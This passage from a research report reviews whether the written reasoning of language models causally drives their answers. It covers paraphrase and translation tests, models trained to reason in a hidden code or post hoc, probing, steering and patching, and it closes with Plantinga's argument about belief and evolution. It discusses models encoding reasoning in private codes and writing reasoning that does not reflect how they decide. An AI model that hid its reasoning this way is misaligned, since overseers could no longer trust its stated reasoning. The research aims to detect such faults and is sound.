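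Wang and Reid also took short reasoning based on correct solutions and padded it with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points. Explaining the same steps more fully, at roughly the same length as the padded version, gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than padding did. On mathematics problems like these, length alone accounts for little of the benefit.

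### Rewording and private codes

The fuller account did better than the padded one although both contained the same steps, so its wording must have helped. Reasoning that works through its meaning should lead to about the same answers when reworded. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrased reasoning and found that accuracy hardly changed, so the exact phrasing probably did not carry hidden information.

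Wang and Reid found that wording had a small effect on accuracy. They produced a short and a long version of the same reasoning, with the same facts, operations and intermediate values, and blanked out the numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer. When a language model judged whether the versions were equivalent, accuracy was typically 1 to 4 points higher with the long version, though for many combinations of model and test the difference could have been due to chance.

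Clearer explanation is a more natural reading of such a difference than a private code, which would be more worrying but fits the results poorly. If a model relied on its own code, its rewriting should preserve that code better than another model's would. Yet on school word problems, OLMo-2-7B gained 0.6 points from the longer version when it did the rewriting itself and 4.1 points when Qwen3-32B did. Qwen3-32B's long versions were also longer than OLMo-2-7B's, so its advantage may not come from clarity alone.

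Translation is a stricter test than paraphrase because it replaces nearly every token and so removes any code that depends on particular words, spelling or punctuation. Getting the same answers from a model given a German translation of its English reasoning would be strong evidence that it was using the text's meaning. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the model might be worse at reading German. A fair comparison would need reasoning that the model originally wrote in German.

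Neither test can rule out every code. A model could encode information in the order of its steps or its choice of examples, and both can survive rewording. Models can also learn to reason in something other than ordinary language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes one that reasons in abstract tokens. Those tokens have no public meaning, and whether they have their own content depends on what determines the meaning of a private code.

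### Models with known faults

To check whether a test can detect coded or idle reasoning, researchers need models known to have the fault. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained such models from Olmo-3-7B-Think, each on three kinds of puzzle, such as finding the largest connected area in a grid. They chose these puzzles because another small model could solve fewer than 20 per cent of each kind without reasoning and more than 90 per cent with it.

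They trained three faulty models and an ordinary one for comparison. The *post-hoc* model finds the right answer in its prompt but writes ordinary reasoning anyway. The *encoded* model writes real reasoning but replaces the numerals and key words using a fixed code. The *internalised* model writes sensible reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, then answers the one it was given. In this report's terms, the post-hoc model represents plain epiphenomenalism, the encoded model a private code, and the internalised model text that helps only through its length.

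Liu and colleagues removed a model's reasoning, had GPT-4o-mini reword it, or replaced it with reasoning of the same length about another puzzle. They measured how each change affected the probability of the model's answer. The table shows when they expected each change to make the answer less likely.

| Model | Reasoning removed | Reasoning reworded | Reasoning replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | No | Yes |
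| Post-hoc | No | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| Encoded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internalised | Yes | No | No |

No single column separates all four models, but the pattern across the three does. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and $p'$ its probability after the change. The score for each change is

$$\frac{\ln p - \ln p'}{-(\ln p + \ln p')}$$

This is 0 if the change makes no difference and approaches 1 as the answer becomes impossible. (For rewording, Liu and colleagues reverse the sign, so that harm gives a negative score.)

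On all three puzzles, the scores diverged from the ordinary model's as expected. Removal identified the post-hoc model, rewording identified the encoded one, and replacement identified the internalised one. On the grid puzzle, however, the effect of rewording was clearest early in training and later faded. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the irregular results.

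These faults are probably easier to detect than naturally occurring ones. The post-hoc model can read its answer in the prompt, whereas a model that reaches its answer by a latent route has to compute it. The encoded model's prompt also contains the key to its code, which would not be true of a model that had developed a code during training. A code learned that way might also be partial or mixed with ordinary language.

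The score can also mislead. If rewording lowers the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is −0.67, although the model would still almost always give that answer. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is slightly larger but scores only −0.07. Since models are often very confident once they have finished reasoning, a harmless paraphrase could look like evidence of a code. Anyone who uses these scores should report the probabilities too.

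### Training on the wrong reasoning

The internalised model writes reasoning about the wrong problem because its training examples contained such reasoning. Researchers have used the same kind of training to test whether a model needs its reasoning to be correct. Valmeekam and colleagues ran one such experiment, and Quanta Magazine reported that replacing correct reasoning with irrelevant reasoning did not harm the model's performance.

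Researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One set of training examples contained only mazes and their solutions. A second set also included a *trace* for each maze, which is a written record of how a standard search algorithm, A\*, explored it. In a third set, the trace in each example came from a different maze than the one being solved. The solutions were correct in all three sets.

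The model trained on solutions alone found a path in 10.0 per cent of new mazes of the same kind. The model trained with correct traces found one in 79.9 per cent, and the model trained with mismatched traces in 83.3 per cent, even though it never wrote a valid trace. On another kind of maze, with randomly placed walls, the model trained with mismatched traces found a path in 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the model trained with correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of traces does not come from the meaning a human reader would give them.

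A model trained on mismatched traces has nothing to gain from their content, because the traces never concerned the maze it was solving. A model trained on correct traces may have learned to use their content, even if its scores are similar, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. To find out whether a particular model uses its trace, a researcher has to change the trace and see what path the model then gives. The traces may also have helped mainly during training, by teaching the model how mazes work, in which case the finished model might not need to write them at all.

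*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a later paper that Kambhampati also co-wrote, points to the opposite conclusion. In it, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained small models on different kinds of trace for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of that length and longer. In two conditions, they scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact.

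| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A program that always answered zero would score about 15 per cent, so the last two models had learned almost nothing that worked on the longest problems. Puduppully and colleagues stress that the model with mismatched traces still answered 82 per cent of the shorter problems. But the model with no traces did better, so that score can't be attributed to the mismatched traces. Mismatched traces had brought a large gain in the mazes, so whether irrelevant traces help evidently depends on the task. On the longer mathematics problems, only traces about the right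 problem helped.

The same experiment shows why an invalid trace is weak evidence that its meaning plays no causal role. A model trained on traces with 10 per cent of their sentences scrambled did as well as one trained on correct traces, even though none of the scrambled traces passed the program's check. The scrambled sentences still contained the right names and numbers, and most of each trace remained readable, so a trace that fails as a derivation can still contain the information the model needs.

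The model trained only on correct traces also produced invalid ones. On problems of 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of its right answers followed an invalid trace. Just over half of those traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. Nearly all of these failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In a worked example, a step should add the number of salivary glands in each manatee but instead adds the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Both numbers happen to be 21, so the total is right and later steps can build on it. The checker correctly rejects the trace, but the model may well have used the trace's content to reach its answer. Such coincidences are common in these problems because the arithmetic wraps round after 22, leaving only 23 possible values.

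Conversely, a trace can be valid in every step and have no effect, as when a model writes a correct derivation of an answer that was already fixed. Validity depends on how the text relates to the problem, not on whether its meaning affects the model's answer. Valmeekam and colleagues took the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The traces became less reliable as derivations, but they may have contributed as much to the model's answers as before.

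Reinforcement learning can also undo the effects of bad examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters to imitate solutions to school word problems. When every solution contained an error, accuracy averaged 13.8 per cent across several kinds of error, including correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. With correct solutions, it was 43.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy to about 60 per cent whichever solutions the model had imitated. It brought the model to 69.3 per cent after the model had imitated just eight three-line examples with wrong sums, compared with 35.0 per cent when it had imitated none.

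Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of reasoning through imitation and learns to reason through reinforcement learning. If so, their result does not support semantic epiphenomenalism, because reinforcement learning may have taught the model to write correct reasoning and use it. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the model learned to do both.

### Giving a word a new meaning

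Every test so far changes the text or the model. Another design would keep both the same and change the meaning of one word in the reasoning by defining it in the prompt. The definition would be part of the model's input, unlike a change in how human readers use the word.

Suppose a model has looked up a delivery note, and a user asks how many whole bottles arrived. The model writes: "The note lists thirty dozen bottles. Nine are broken, so I need to take 9 from the total." With the ordinary meaning of "dozen", the answer is 351. A researcher then adds a line at the start of the prompt saying that "dozen" means ten in this company's records. The reasoning stays the same, token for token, but now implies 291. The researcher has the model answer immediately after the reasoning, so it can't rewrite the reasoning to suit the definition.

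If the answer changes to 291, the model must have combined the definition with the number thirty, which appears only in the reasoning. The length, style and wording of the reasoning are the same as before, so they cannot explain the change. Such a change would be better evidence that the content of the reasoning affects the answer than an edit to the text can provide.

An answer of 351 would be harder to interpret. The model would still have used the text, since the question does not contain the number of bottles, but it would have taken "dozen" to mean twelve. It might treat "thirty dozen" as a fixed cue for 360, or it might have failed to apply the definition. A model that needed only the length of the text could not find either number. Any other answer might just mean that the extra line had confused the model.

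As controls, the researcher could define "dozen" as twelve, which should change nothing, or give a new meaning to a word that does not appear in the reasoning. The researcher should also ask the model directly what thirty dozen is under the new definition, to check that the model can apply it. The redefined word must not appear in the question, or the definition would change the question as well.

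Even a clear result would not affect the strong thesis, because the definition changes the input as a whole, although the reasoning stays the same. The result also would not show that the model reads its reasoning this way when nobody has supplied a definition.

No published experiment seems to have applied this design to a fixed chain of thought, but researchers have tested parts of it. The design requires models to follow a stated definition. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task in which the prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, and in over half of the model families the largest did no better than chance. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave 1,244 items of this kind to newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 per cent, and DeepSeek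 V4.1 Flash on only 63.0 per cent. The design would therefore suit only some current models.

Wu and Xiao also came close to the full design with other kinds of text. They asked models the same questions with and without a definition of a key term. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list, and GPT-5.6-terra misjudged what a clause required unless it was given that definition. On questions about invented companies' vocabulary, definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. So these models can use a stipulated meaning when they answer, at least when the text is not their own reasoning.

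The reasoning might cancel the definition, however. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 pairs of words, this raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 per cent in sentences that called for its new meaning. But a single sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way, placed between the instruction and the test sentence, made the model prefer "mouse" again. A chain of thought written with ordinary meanings in mind could have the same effect. The delivery example reduces this risk, because "thirty dozen bottles" makes equally good sense whether a dozen is ten or twelve.

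## Intervening on the model's internal states

A text edit can show that an answer depends on the written reasoning, but not how the text affects it. If the answer stays the same, researchers also can't tell from the edit whether the model ignored the text or silently corrected it. These cases differ inside the model, so researchers also read and alter its hidden states.

### Probes, steering and patching

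A probe uses a hidden state to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions, and each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. If the states before a "yes" average (3, 1) and those before a "no" average (1, 1), the difference, (2, 0), is a direction from "no" to "yes". A new state of (2.8, 0.9) is close to the "yes" average, so the probe predicts "yes". A successful probe shows that the state contains information about the answer, but the model may never use that information.

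*Steering* tests whether the direction can affect the answer. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs. For example, adding (2, 0) to a typical "no" state of (1, 1) gives a typical "yes" state, and the researcher checks whether the model now outputs "yes". Adding any large vector may disturb the model, so a good experiment also tests an equally large vector in an unrelated direction.

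*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24, and a researcher replaces the state at the last token of the question with the corresponding state from a run on 17 times 25. If the answer changes from 408 to 425, the new state carried the information that distinguishes the two problems.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer only through hidden states. Showing that a hidden state causes the answer is therefore not evidence against the reasoning's causal role unless we also know where the information in that state came from.

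### Answers that precede the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers already present in a model's internal state before it writes any reasoning. They tested five models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters each, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. For each model and question set, they built a probe from the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, using 500 questions, and tested it on 500 more.

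They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In a separate test, they took 50 correct responses from each model on each set and replaced the reasoning with dots or with a version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Question | Probe's AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by false reasoning |
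|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probes did worst on the logic questions, where reasoning helped the most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. On the other question sets, they could usually predict the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

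But the models did not always keep to that answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe scored 1.000 and dots changed only 6 per cent of answers, but false reasoning changed 78 per cent. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them.

A probe may also detect a feature of the question rather than an answer. In one test sentence, someone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. A state that represents this as impossible would predict "yes" even if the model had not yet connected that impossibility with the question. Cox and colleagues favour this kind of reading. When they translated the anachronism directions into words, "impossible" was among the top results for several models.

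### What steering did to the reasoning

Cox and colleagues then steered the models away from their correct answers. In every combination of model and question set, steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering equally strongly along a random perpendicular direction. But as the random steering grew stronger, it generally changed about half the answers, as guessing would. The difference between the two directions was clearest in the larger models.

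In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it correctly answered "no". When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer.

To see how common this was, they had GPT-5-mini judge the reasoning that led to wrong answers under steering. A random sample of 200 cases divided as follows:

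| Reasoning after steering | Cases |
|---|---|
| False premises that support the new answer | 47 |
| True premises that do not support it | 40 |
| False premises that do not support it either | 108 |
| No fault found | 5 |

On a second pass, GPT-5-mini gave the same label in 81.5 per cent of cases. The third row has the most cases, and these became more common as the steering grew stronger. Much of the sample therefore shows reasoning breaking down rather than a model defending an answer it had already chosen.

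In the Messi case, the content of the written reasoning may have affected the answer, even though the reasoning looks post-hoc. Steering may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and the new answer follows from that claim. The cases with true premises are better evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the text, because what the model wrote did not support its answer. But Cox and colleagues also steered the answer tokens, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the answer directly. Stopping the steering before the answer would rule out that explanation.

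They found much less in a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. Probes on this model scored above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering hardly changed its answers, even on those.

Other reasoning models do seem to favour a decision before they start reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call an outside tool. On both of its benchmarks, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before any reasoning. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and almost perfect by its end. The prediction made before reasoning matched the one at the end in over 80 per cent of cases. In the rest, the apparent decision changed.

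The strongest steering reversed 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. With steering, it produced reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100.

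Esakkiraja and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards calling a tool worked in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. This suggests that part of the steering's effect came through the written reasoning. But they steered the model throughout its output, so the steering also acted on many more tokens when reasoning was switched on.

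*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model trained to decide whether to intervene. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. The probe's AUC stayed near that level for most of the reasoning and rose sharply at the end. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position scored 0.997. So the same model may decide early or late depending on whether it is about to reason. Even a confident early prediction from a probe can be wrong, as in the reversals that Boppana and colleagues observed.

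### Patching the reasoning

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on its hidden states at the positions of the written reasoning. The first version of their paper, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, presented this measurement as half of a system for auditing models. The other half scored the text for signs of manipulation. The current version, *Bypassing the Rationale*, focuses on the causal measurement and moves the manipulation score to an appendix.

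Let $y$ be a fixed reference answer, $x$ a prompt that includes reasoning, and $x_0$ the same prompt without it. Let $R$ be the positions of the reasoning in $x$, and $N$ an equal number of random positions elsewhere in $x$. To patch $R$, the researchers run the model on $x$ but replace its hidden states at those positions with the states at the same positions in $x_0$. They measure the fall in the log-probability of the answer:

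$$D_R = \max\bigl(0,\ \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid \text{patch}_R(x, x_0))\bigr)$$

Patching $N$ instead gives $D_N$, which serves as a control for the damage that any patch might do. The CoT Mediation Index is then

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_R - D_N)}{\max(D_R + D_N,\ \epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An index near 1 means that the answer depends much more on the reasoning's positions than on the others. The researchers call $1 - \text{CMI}$ the *bypass* score, and treat a high value as a sign that the model reached its answer by another route.

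The index varied widely. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it was 0 on both factual questions, at most 0.125 on three arithmetic problems, and between 0 and 0.564 on three logic problems. For DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, it averaged 0.37 on 20 school word problems; five scored 0 and one scored 0.868. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 0.01 for both the true and the false answers.

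These figures are averages over layers, so they can hide a strong effect in a few layers. Two of the arithmetic problems had low averages but reached an index of 1 at some layers, so the researchers caution that a low average does not mean the reasoning contributed nothing.

The index can also be 0 when the reasoning matters a great deal. Suppose patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 3, which cuts its probability to about a twentieth of its original value, and patching random positions, some of them in the question, has the same effect. The index is then 0 and the bypass score is 1, although the answer depended on both the question and the reasoning.

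The TruthfulQA result has a simpler explanation than bypassed reasoning, since those prompts contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no reasoning to bypass. Patching may also give the model the answer, because it copies states from the same positions in the prompt without reasoning. In that prompt, the answer comes straight after the question, where the other prompt has its reasoning. The word problems did include worked solutions, but these came from the dataset, not the model.

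### What else the reasoning's states carry

Even a well-controlled patch would not isolate the effect of the text's content, because the hidden state at each reasoning token also depends on the question and any instructions. The state at the token "bottles" can contain the number of crates, a plan for the sum or a guess at the answer, none of which the word expresses.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, show how much information these states can carry. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to solve school word problems step by step, then to give only the answer. In the second run, they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with the state of a single token from the first run's reasoning. For more than 99 per cent of problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer, including nearly all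 the problems the model had got wrong when reasoning step by step. Without patches or written reasoning, the models answered only 8.7 and 19.8 per cent of problems correctly.

That figure counts a success if any one patch worked, and the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers. Individual patches worked much less often. For Llama, they succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time when they came from the first quarter of the reasoning and 22.0 per cent when they came from the last. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7 per cent of the replacements still produced the right answer.

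Patches from early tokens worked better than patches from later ones, but early tokens come before most of the calculation, so their patches can't contain intermediate results that the model found by writing later steps. They may instead carry the instruction to reason. After many patches the model wrote out a full solution despite the request for a bare answer, and Llama was right in 62.5 per cent of those cases, against 10.8 per cent when it gave only an answer. When the model wrote out a solution, the patch may have made it reason in writing again rather than shown that it could reach the answer without doing so.

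In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report a follow-up on 25 tasks. They combined the states from successful and failed patches into a separate direction for each question. Rotating a single hidden state towards this direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent, with the model writing only 19 tokens on average. Ordinary written reasoning reached 69 per cent. But they had used the correct answer to decide which patches counted as successful, so the direction may partly encode that answer. Averaging the directions across the questions in a task removed the whole gain.

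A patch can transfer something like a general readiness to reason, which is neither the content of the written reasoning nor a latent answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) moved internal signals from runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B with reasoning into runs without it. Signals from a different problem still moved the output towards what the model produces with reasoning, though less than signals from the same problem, while random signals did not.

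### Shared concepts

A model may use the same internal concepts when it reasons as when it answers directly. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five models and four sets of questions to test whether this overlap shows that the reasoning reflects how the model decides. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept.

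They compared the features active at the answer's position with and without reasoning. Then they removed the shared features from the run without reasoning and recorded how far the answer's probability fell:

$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shared features removed})$$

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability considerably, whereas removing the same number of random active features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted how far the probability fell. About 54 per cent of cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect, compared with about 50 per cent of all cases. Strong overlap between the two runs is therefore weak evidence that the shared features matter to the answer.

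A large $\Delta p$ does not show that the text influenced the answer, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of faithful reasoning. In their main measurement, they removed features from a run that contains no reasoning, and they kept only cases where the model gave the same answer in both runs. The overlap and the fall in probability could both be large if the question activated the same concepts in each run and the text had no effect, as in the earlier common-cause diagram.

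### Blocking attention

A more direct way to study the path from text to answer is to block it. In a transformer, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through *attention*, in which each layer draws on the hidden states at earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this separately and weight the earlier tokens differently.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found that some attention heads in the middle layers of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attended to successive parts of the reasoning, roughly in order, as the model wrote its answer. Strong attention to a token does not prove that the token influences the answer, so they also altered the hidden states at key reasoning tokens and found that this could change the answer. The result is evidence that answers depend on the hidden states at those tokens, but not that they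 depend on the meaning of the words there.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They analysed 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

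Bogdan and colleagues checked the attention-blocking method by comparing it with resampling. The two measures of influence agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They did not expect close agreement, because blocking attention measures direct effects within a fixed text, while resampling also includes effects on what the model writes next. Wei and colleagues point out another difference, which is that blocking measures the change in the probabilities of all the tokens the model might have written, not in the probability of the sentence it did write.

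Distance may explain part of the agreement. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the blocking scores with the logical links between steps in the reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B. The scores identified those links no better than assuming that each step depends on the nearest ones. But influence may in fact be local. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden state at the end of one written step at a time and forced an answer at each later step. The largest effect was usually at the next step. In models trained to reason in hidden states instead of words, influence skipped steps much more often.

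Blocking attention to a sentence removes at once its meaning, its wording and any information about the question in its hidden states. Like deletion, it therefore cannot show that the meaning was what mattered.

Blocking the answer from attending to the question is not enough to close the latent route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes why, using models that answer questions about images. The tokens between the question and the answer had already copied information from the question into their hidden states, and the answer could still attend to those tokens. A chain of thought puts hundreds or thousands of such tokens between the question and the answer.

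### Edits that would separate the routes

These studies suggest that a model's answer may depend on what its written reasoning says, on information about the question held at the reasoning's token positions, or directly on the question. An experiment has to separate these three routes, and could do so by combining an edit to the text with two edits to the model's internal states.

In the earlier example, a shop receives 17 crates of 24 bottles, and nine bottles are broken. The model's reasoning might read: "That makes 408 bottles. Nine are broken, so I need to take 9 from the total." The model normally answers 399. The researcher also runs the model with the same reasoning but a question that mentions 18 crates, for which the right answer is 423. The table shows what each edit would do if the answer depended entirely on one route.

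| Edit | What the text says | Question information at the text's positions | The question directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 408 to 418 in the text | 409 | 399 | 399 |
| At the text's positions, use hidden states from the 18-crate run | 399 | 423 | 399 |
| At the question's positions, use hidden states from the 18-crate run, and keep the original states at the text's positions | 399 | 399 | 423 |

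In both internal edits, the researcher replaces or keeps the states at every layer so the model can't recompute them from the other positions. The text must not restate the number of crates, and the two questions need the same number of tokens so the positions line up.

Ordinary patching lacks the second edit. Both runs contain the same text, so the transplanted states can differ from the ones they replace only in the information they carry about the question. If the answer changes to 423, that information reached the answer through the text's positions, even though it is not part of the text's content.

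The internal edits would also help explain why a model reads 418 and still answers 399. The researcher would repeat them with 418 in the text. If the model corrects the total as it reads, it should answer 423 after the second edit, because the transplanted states would contain a correction based on 18 crates. If it ignores the text and works from the question, its answer should change only after the third edit.

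None of the studies above carried out all three edits. A real model would probably give mixed results. The internal edits could also disrupt its processing by combining states that never occur together, so the researcher should check that its answers move to 423 and not merely away from 399. If the answer changed to 409 after the first edit, the model might have used the sentence's meaning or just the numeral, so the researcher would also need to test the earlier rewordings in dozens.

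## Whether training favours reasoning whose meaning matters

The experiments above test trained models. One can also ask whether training is likely to make the meaning of a model's reasoning matter. Plantinga asked a similar question about evolution and human belief in the second half of his argument.

### Why selection might ignore truth

Plantinga argues that if the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, natural selection cannot act on that content or on whether it is true. Creatures with mostly false beliefs could then survive as well as creatures with mostly true ones. He cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a nervous system's main function is to get the body where it needs to be, and that truth comes last.

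Plantinga calls a creature's faculties reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. Let $R$ be the claim that his imaginary population has reliable faculties, and $C$ the claim that the content of their beliefs affects their behaviour. If we take naturalism and evolution for granted throughout,

$$P(R) = P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)$$

Plantinga puts $P(C)$ at 0.3, $P(R \mid C)$ at 0.9 and $P(R \mid \neg C)$ at 0.2, which gives $R$ a probability of 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. He admits that exact numbers are laughable here. He also allows that the probabilities may be impossible to estimate, but thinks that would be just as bad for the naturalist.

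The total depends heavily on the first estimate, $P(C)$. If the other two stay the same, the total exceeds one half once $P(C)$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Plantinga's reason for a low $P(C)$ was that a neural structure would have the same effects if its content were different, but this thought experiment has the problems described earlier. His argument is therefore stronger if it doesn't need that premise.

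### False beliefs that work

Plantinga thinks it can, because a false belief may also affect behaviour through its content, as in the alligator case. He also gives the example of Paul, a prehistoric hominid who runs from a tiger. Paul might want to pet the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do it, or he might take the tiger for the starting signal of a race he hopes to win. Many combinations of belief and desire would make him run in the same way, and many of them include a false belief. To show that a whole set of beliefs could be false in this way, Plantinga supposes that Paul thinks every plant and animal around him is a witch. Paul's belief "That witch is dangerous" would be false, but holding it would keep him as safe as holding the corresponding true belief.

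In his 2007 reply to Draper on Internet Infidels, Plantinga grants that beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content. He imagines the first creature to have a belief, an early member of the worm species *C. elegans*. Some property of its neurons causes useful behaviour and also gives rise to a content. Selection favours the property because of the behaviour, and Plantinga sees no reason why the content should be true, or even concern the worm's surroundings. It could be like the content of a dream. He therefore puts the probability that any given belief is true at one half. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, and reliability requires three quarters of them to be true, the probability of reliability is

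$$\sum_{k=750}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1000} < 10^{-58}$$

The arithmetic is right, but a real animal's beliefs are not independent. A creature that misjudges distances will have many false beliefs at once. Plantinga adds that even if the beliefs depend on one another as much as possible, the probability of reliability can't exceed one half. This figure is more relevant, and it follows directly from the assumption that each belief is as likely to be false as true.

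That assumption rests on a lack of evidence either way. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) point out that nobody has found a consistent rule for turning ignorance into probabilities, though they are discussing another step of an earlier version of the argument. Suppose we know only that a creature believes water lies in a particular one of four possible directions. Treating "true" and "false" as equally likely gives the belief a probability of one half, while treating the four directions as equally likely gives it one quarter.

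### What could tie true belief to survival

In *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, the philosopher Stephen Law argues that we can't assign just any content to a neural structure. His main example is a thirsty human whose only reachable water is five miles to the south. Suppose that a certain neural structure, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south. Law thinks it follows from what we mean by belief that this structure probably means that there is water five miles south, and is much less likely to mean that the water is to the north or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia.

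A state's content may depend only partly on the behaviour it causes. Law compares this to a points system in which a state needs 30 points to count as having a certain content. Causing one kind of behaviour might add 20 points and causing another might subtract 12, while some points come from properties unrelated to behaviour. If content works roughly like this, selection for walking towards water also tends to select for true beliefs about where the water is.

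The argument works even if semantic epiphenomenalism is true. The neural structure may make the human walk south purely because of how it is wired, with its meaning playing no causal role. Because the structure has that effect, it probably means that there is water to the south, so the humans who survive will tend to have true beliefs.

Law's example takes the desire for water as given, whereas Plantinga's stories about Paul depend on changing the desire along with the belief. A defender of Plantinga could say that the walker wants to avoid water and believes that there is none to the south. But a desire also affects what someone does in other situations. Someone who wanted to avoid water would not drink on arrival, unless we added another odd belief to explain it. Each added belief makes the interpretation more contrived. The witch beliefs are harder to dismiss, because they lead to the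 same behaviour as true beliefs in every situation. They are also mostly right about where things are and what they do, and wrong only about one added property. Law presents the conceptual link as a plausible suggestion that Plantinga has yet to rule out.

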